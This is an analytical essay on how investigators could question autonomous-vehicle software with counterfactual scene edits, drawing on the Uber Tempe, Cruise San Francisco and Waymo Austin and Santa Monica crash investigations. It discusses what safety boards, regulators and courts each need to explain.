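| Verification | "For every image within two brightness levels of the logged one, the network plans to enter the intersection." | What it would have planned with the signal off, and whether any verifier can handle the whole network |
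| Re-running an edited recording | "With the signal edited out, the car waited in all 300 runs, so in scenes like these it would probably move less than 1 percent of the time." | Whether the edited scenes are realistic, and whether waiting would have prevented the crash |
| Reading the stated reasons | "Just before it planned the path, the model produced text that gave the turn signal as its reason for moving." | Whether the signal had any effect on the path |

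Re-running the software is the most useful of these for telling a reasonable car from an impatient one, because it tests whether the signal affected the decision. The stated reason can help her choose what to edit, as it did for Manalu and colleagues. But it may leave out something that influenced the path, so she should also try editing other objects near the path and the car's recorded speed.

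## What real crash investigations have established

The investigators in the four cases below do not appear to have used formal queries like soid's. They worked from logs, video, inspections and simulations. When they asked counterfactual questions, they mostly asked whether a collision would still have happened, not what the driving software would have decided. But some of their findings answer the command question, and the cases suggest which altered scenes would have been worth trying.

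### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle travelling at 39 mph hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The records of this crash are unusually good. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on the driving software's logs, video from inside and outside the car, the safety operator's phone records, and Volvo's separate built-in recorders. Investigators checked that the motion data from the software logs and the Volvo recorders agreed. They also inspected the brakes and found no defect, which ruled out a brake failure. A factual query alone can't do that.

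The logs show what the software took Herzberg to be, and where it expected her to go:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Software's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above | None |
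| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Holds off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Plans a gradual slowdown and sounds an alert |

The software predicted an object's path from its classification and earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever the classification changed. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it treated her as a new object and predicted that she would stay still or travel along her lane like traffic.

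The car slowed slightly during this time, from 44.8 to 43.2 mph. The NTSB traced this to a right turn that the software had planned for the next intersection. An investigator with only the event data recorder's data could easily have mistaken the slowing for a response to Herzberg.

Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they were worried about false alarms. When avoiding a collision required very hard braking, the software waited while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. It didn't alert her when the wait began. After the delay, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that would prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually.

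Those limits capped deceleration at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s² per second. Based on the NTSB's speeds, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began. From 43.2 mph, a car needs about 27 metres to stop at 7 m/s². Police found in tests that this car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres if the brakes had reached full force instantly. Because real brakes take time to reach full force, the car would probably have hit her anyway, but at a much lower speed.

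Removing the delay would not have helped much by itself. Even if the software had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as its limits allowed, deceleration would have built up so gradually that, by a rough calculation, the car would still have hit her at over 30 mph. The decision at 1.2 seconds is the most conspicuous one in the log, but an investigator who treated it as the critical moment could overlook the much better chance the software had to save her two or three seconds earlier.

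### The counterfactuals in the Uber report

The NTSB reported what would probably have happened with an attentive operator, with Volvo's own emergency braking switched on, and with newer Uber software.

The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds. An attentive driver would have had Herzberg in view by the time the car left a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. Full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time.

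Uber had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. In 17, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear, though it didn't necessarily stop. In the other three, it hit her at under 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, which makes the result look better than it should.

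Uber then simulated the crash with its software from September 2018. This version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked in time.

Uber's simulation comes closest to testing what the software would have decided, but it ran a new version of the program in the original scene, whereas soid varies the scene and leaves the program unchanged. The new version remembered an object's earlier positions after its label changed, allowed for people crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer delayed braking. The simulation suggests that these changes together would have saved Herzberg, but it doesn't show which of them mattered.

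The NTSB's report is unclear about why the software failed to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian. One passage attributes the failure to the lack of a crosswalk, but another says the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks and didn't assume that they meant to cross. An investigator could have tested the first explanation by adding a crosswalk to the original software's map and re-running the logged sensor data. If the labels still alternated, the missing crosswalk was not why the software misclassified her.

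She could also fix the label at "pedestrian" from 4.2 seconds onwards and let the software keep Herzberg's earlier positions. According to the NTSB, the software "might" have predicted a midblock crossing for someone it consistently classified as a pedestrian. A counterfactual query tests whether it would have done so in this case.

The report doesn't explain why the labels kept changing, beyond noting that identifying objects is hard for any such system. Because of a slight communication delay, investigators also couldn't tell from the log whether the car had begun responding to the command to slow gradually by the time the operator grabbed the wheel, 0.02 seconds before impact.

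### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The robotaxi hit her and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then began to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

The critical decision was to move again after the stop. Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical causes. According to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*, Exponent found that the software had accurately detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before the first collision, but then misclassified the Cruise car's own collision with her as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop.

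These findings show that the software commanded the movement, and nothing in them points to a brake failure. The command may even have followed a sensible rule, since a car bumped from the side should presumably get out of traffic. Applying that rule here was disastrous because the software had misidentified what happened.

Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors that Exponent held responsible. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. A list like this does not settle whether correcting one error would have been enough. Two invented programs show the difference:

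| Input the investigator corrects | Program that stops if any of the three is right | Program that responds only to the woman's location |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (the real scene) | Pulls over | Pulls over |
| The woman's location | Stops | Stops |
| The part of the car that hit her | Stops | Pulls over |
| The car's own position | Stops | Pulls over |

All three errors occur with either program, but with the one on the right, two of them had no effect on the decision to pull over. A third program might stop only if two of the inputs were correct, so the investigator should also try correcting inputs in combination. With three inputs that can each be right or wrong, there are only seven altered scenes to test, a very small family for soid. The answers would also help engineers, who need to know whether one repair would be enough.

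Exponent also concluded that a human driver would have done better than the robotaxi. This comparison is useful for judging the car, but it doesn't help explain the software's decision.

Outsiders have limited means of checking this. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the crash on the published report, which consists of 109 pages by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, mostly about who at Cruise knew what and whom they told, and 86 redacted pages by Exponent. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include both Cruise and GM, and that its report leaves out GM's internal discussions. Exponent's engineering may still be right, but a redacted analysis paid for by the company is a poor substitute for access to the program.

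California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, before any of these findings came out. According to Cruise, one of the stated reasons was that the company had failed to disclose, in a meeting the morning after the crash, that the car had pulled forward and dragged the woman. Fortune reports that Cruise told some regulators early on only that the car had stopped after hitting her. This was true, but it left out the car's later movement, which most needed explaining.

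### Waymo and the school bus in Austin, 2026

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report based largely on video, describes how the robotaxi then passed the bus.

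Three other cars passed the bus. The Waymo sent the company's remote assistance staff the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Another car followed it. Nobody was hurt.

The order of events makes it look as though the agent's mistake caused the car to move. It probably did, but the car might have been about to move anyway. An investigator could find out by setting the critical moment just after the reply arrived and changing only the reply:

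| Altered reply | Software's decision | What this would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Yes" | Wait | The agent's answer made the difference |
| "Yes" | Go | The software would have passed the bus whatever the agent said |
| No reply yet | Wait | The software needed an answer before it would move |
| No reply yet | Go | The software could move without an answer |

The "Go" rows are worth taking seriously because Waymo had recalled its software a month earlier for a fault that could produce the same behaviour. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo wrote that cars that stopped for a school bus would sometimes set off again before the bus had turned off its lights or retracted its stop arm. Waymo said every affected car had the corrected software by November 2025, so this one presumably did too. If it would have driven on after a "Yes", the correction had not worked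 in this scene.

Because soid examines only a limited window after the critical moment, an investigator who found that the car would decide to wait would have to repeat the question at later moments until the bus retracted its arms. The cars in the recall stopped but then left too early. A car that waits for two seconds after a "Yes" and then drives past the stop arm would look blameless in a query with a two-second window.

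She could also keep the reply at "No" and vary what the car's sensors had registered, to test whether the software would have waited if it had been nearly certain that the lights were flashing. If it would still have gone, one mistaken answer from a person could override anything the sensors detected. The responsibility would then look quite different from a case in which the software was unsure and the agent settled the matter. She could also remove the four cars that had already passed, to test whether the software took other drivers' behaviour as a sign that it could go.

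None of this would explain why the agent said "No". The passing cars could have misled the agent too, or the picture might have been poor. soid can't question a person, but investigators can interview the agent and look at the images that were on the screen. The NTSB has not yet explained the agent's answer or determined a probable cause.

### Whether Waymo's correction worked

NHTSA had opened an inquiry into the wider problem in October 2025, after media reports of one incident (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Austin's school district later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The NTSB has also been investigating another Austin case, from 25 March 2026, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event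 involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether a recall had fixed the problem. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* quotes the agency as saying that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy. NHTSA also wants to "identify the causes of the conditions leading to the post-remedy reports."

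Most of the incidents came after the correction, which shows that the new software did not eliminate the problem, though it may still have reduced it. Suppose Waymo's cars passed four stopped school buses a month before the correction and two a month after it, and the count covers three months before and nine months after. There would be 12 incidents before and 18 after, so 60 percent would come after the correction even though it had halved the monthly rate. A fair comparison would need the number of times Waymo's cars met stopped school buses in each period.

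Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March 2026. That is also hard to interpret, because a citation requires someone to catch the violation and choose to issue it, and schools were closed for much of the summer.

NHTSA could test the correction more directly by running the old and new software on the logs of the later incidents. If both versions drive on, the correction does not cover those scenes. If the old version drives on and the new one waits, but the real car drove on, then the log or the recorded software version is wrong, or the inputs are missing something, such as a remote agent's reply.

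### Waymo and the child in Santa Monica, 2026

Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), also preliminary, uses video from a school surveillance camera and the car. At about 8:30 in the morning, five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the last one, on the side away from the Waymo, and ran across the road between that car and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it. The Waymo had no passengers and was travelling at 17 mph. It braked and hit her near its front-right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

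Waymo said that the car had slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If that estimate is right, the difference matters, because an impact at 14 mph has more than five times the energy of one at 6 mph.

The 14 mph figure comes from a model of a human driver, presumably the one that Waymo's researchers have published under the name NIEON. The name stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict", so this driver is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The method works roughly as follows:

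1. Reconstruct the scene, including the speed and position of everyone in it.
2. Estimate when events would start to surprise an attentive driver, and how quickly the danger would become clear.
3. Use data on how people responded in real conflicts to estimate when the driver would react.
4. Simulate the driver's braking or steering from that moment, and read off the speed at any contact.

The result can be very sensitive to step 3. If the car and the modelled human both brake at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 3.6 metres and slowing from 17 to 14 mph takes 1.3 metres. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, which is 0.3 seconds at 17 mph. On these assumptions, Waymo's claim implies that its software started to brake about 0.3 seconds sooner than an attentive person would have. That is quite believable for a computer, but a small error in the estimated reaction time would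 change the 14 mph estimate considerably.

### Why the comparison doesn't explain the decision

The reference model contains a road, a child and a simulated driver. It contains nothing from Waymo's driving software, so it can't show what the software's decisions depended on. A car with fast sensors and good brakes could also do better than the simulated driver in an emergency, even if it had been driving too fast for the street.

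The comparison also seems to give the human the same approach speed as the car. This is reasonable for measuring emergency braking, but it leaves out the possibility that a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a line of cars outside a school. If the modelled human takes one second to react, then at 17 mph they travel 7.6 metres before braking and another 1.3 metres before hitting the girl at 14 mph. At 13 mph, the same person would travel 5.8 metres before braking and stop in another 2.4, about 0.7 metres short of her. This assumes that the girl ran out when the car was the same distance away, but it shows how much the starting speed can matter.

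NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" near the school. Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. That can be true even if the car was not cautious enough before the child appeared. Nobody could have known that this child would run out at that moment, but most drivers know that children sometimes do at drop-off time.

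Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably speeding moments before the crash, because the limit next to the school is 15 mph. The NTSB places the collision about 40 feet past the end of the 15 mph zone, where the limit is 25 mph, so 17 mph was legal there.

The car may or may not have been speeding before that. It had recently turned from a stop sign, so it was probably still gaining speed. If it left the 15 mph zone at exactly 15 mph and braked hard for the last 12 feet, it had about 28 feet in which to reach 17 mph. That requires a gentle acceleration of about 0.75 m/s². On the published facts, the car could have obeyed both limits or broken the lower one. Its speed log would settle the question.

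To find out how the software chose its speed, an investigator would set the critical moment soon after the turn, before the girl was in the road. The investigator could then change the time to a Sunday afternoon, remove the queue of cars, or add children on the pavement, and ask whether the software would have chosen a different speed. If it would have driven at 17 mph in all those scenes, none of these things affected its speed. If it would have driven at 22 mph on a Sunday, it had slowed down for the school run. Neither answer would establish whether 17 mph was cautious enough, which NHTSA has to judge.

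### What safety boards, regulators and courts need

The word "why" means something different to each body that might investigate a crash like these.

| Body | What it has to decide | What it needs to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety board | What would prevent similar crashes | Everything that allowed the crash to happen, including the company's practices |
| Regulator | Whether a fleet has a defect, whether a correction works, or whether a company should keep its permit | Whether the same software would do the same thing in other scenes |
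| Court | Who is liable for this crash, and sometimes how severely to punish them | What caused this harm, and what the responsible people knew or intended |

The NTSB does not assign blame, and US law bars the use of its accident reports in civil suits for damages. It can therefore consider a wide range of causes. In the Uber case, it named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight of testing, and Herzberg's decision to cross there. To make its recommendations on safety management and state approval of tests, it didn't need to know exactly how much the discarded tracking history contributed compared with the braking delay.

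Safety board investigations are also slow. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the final Austin report to take 12 to 24 months. Meanwhile, thousands of cars with similar software remain on the road, and NHTSA is concerned with those cars. A regulator uses one crash mainly as evidence of what the rest of the fleet might do. "Would" and "might" queries over large families of scenes suit this purpose well, because one answer can cover many situations that no car has met yet. A permit decision may require much less information. California could suspend Cruise over what the company had failed to disclose, without knowing why the software had pulled over.

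A court has to decide a case about one injured person and one crash. Suppose the girl's family sued Waymo. Their lawyers would want to know whether the software took the school into account when it set the car's speed, and they could find out by questioning the program. They would also have to show that a lower speed would have prevented or softened the impact, which requires an environment model. To win punitive damages, as the plaintiffs did in *Benavides v. Tesla*, they would probably need evidence about people at Waymo, such as whether engineers knew that the software did not slow down for school queues.

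No official investigators asked whether the software was reasonable, impatient or pathological. NHTSA's question about caution near the school comes closest, since a car that doesn't adjust for the risk to children is much like the impatient one. But NHTSA can order a recall if the software is unsafe, regardless of what purpose its decisions fit. Functional intention would matter most to a court choosing between negligence and something worse.
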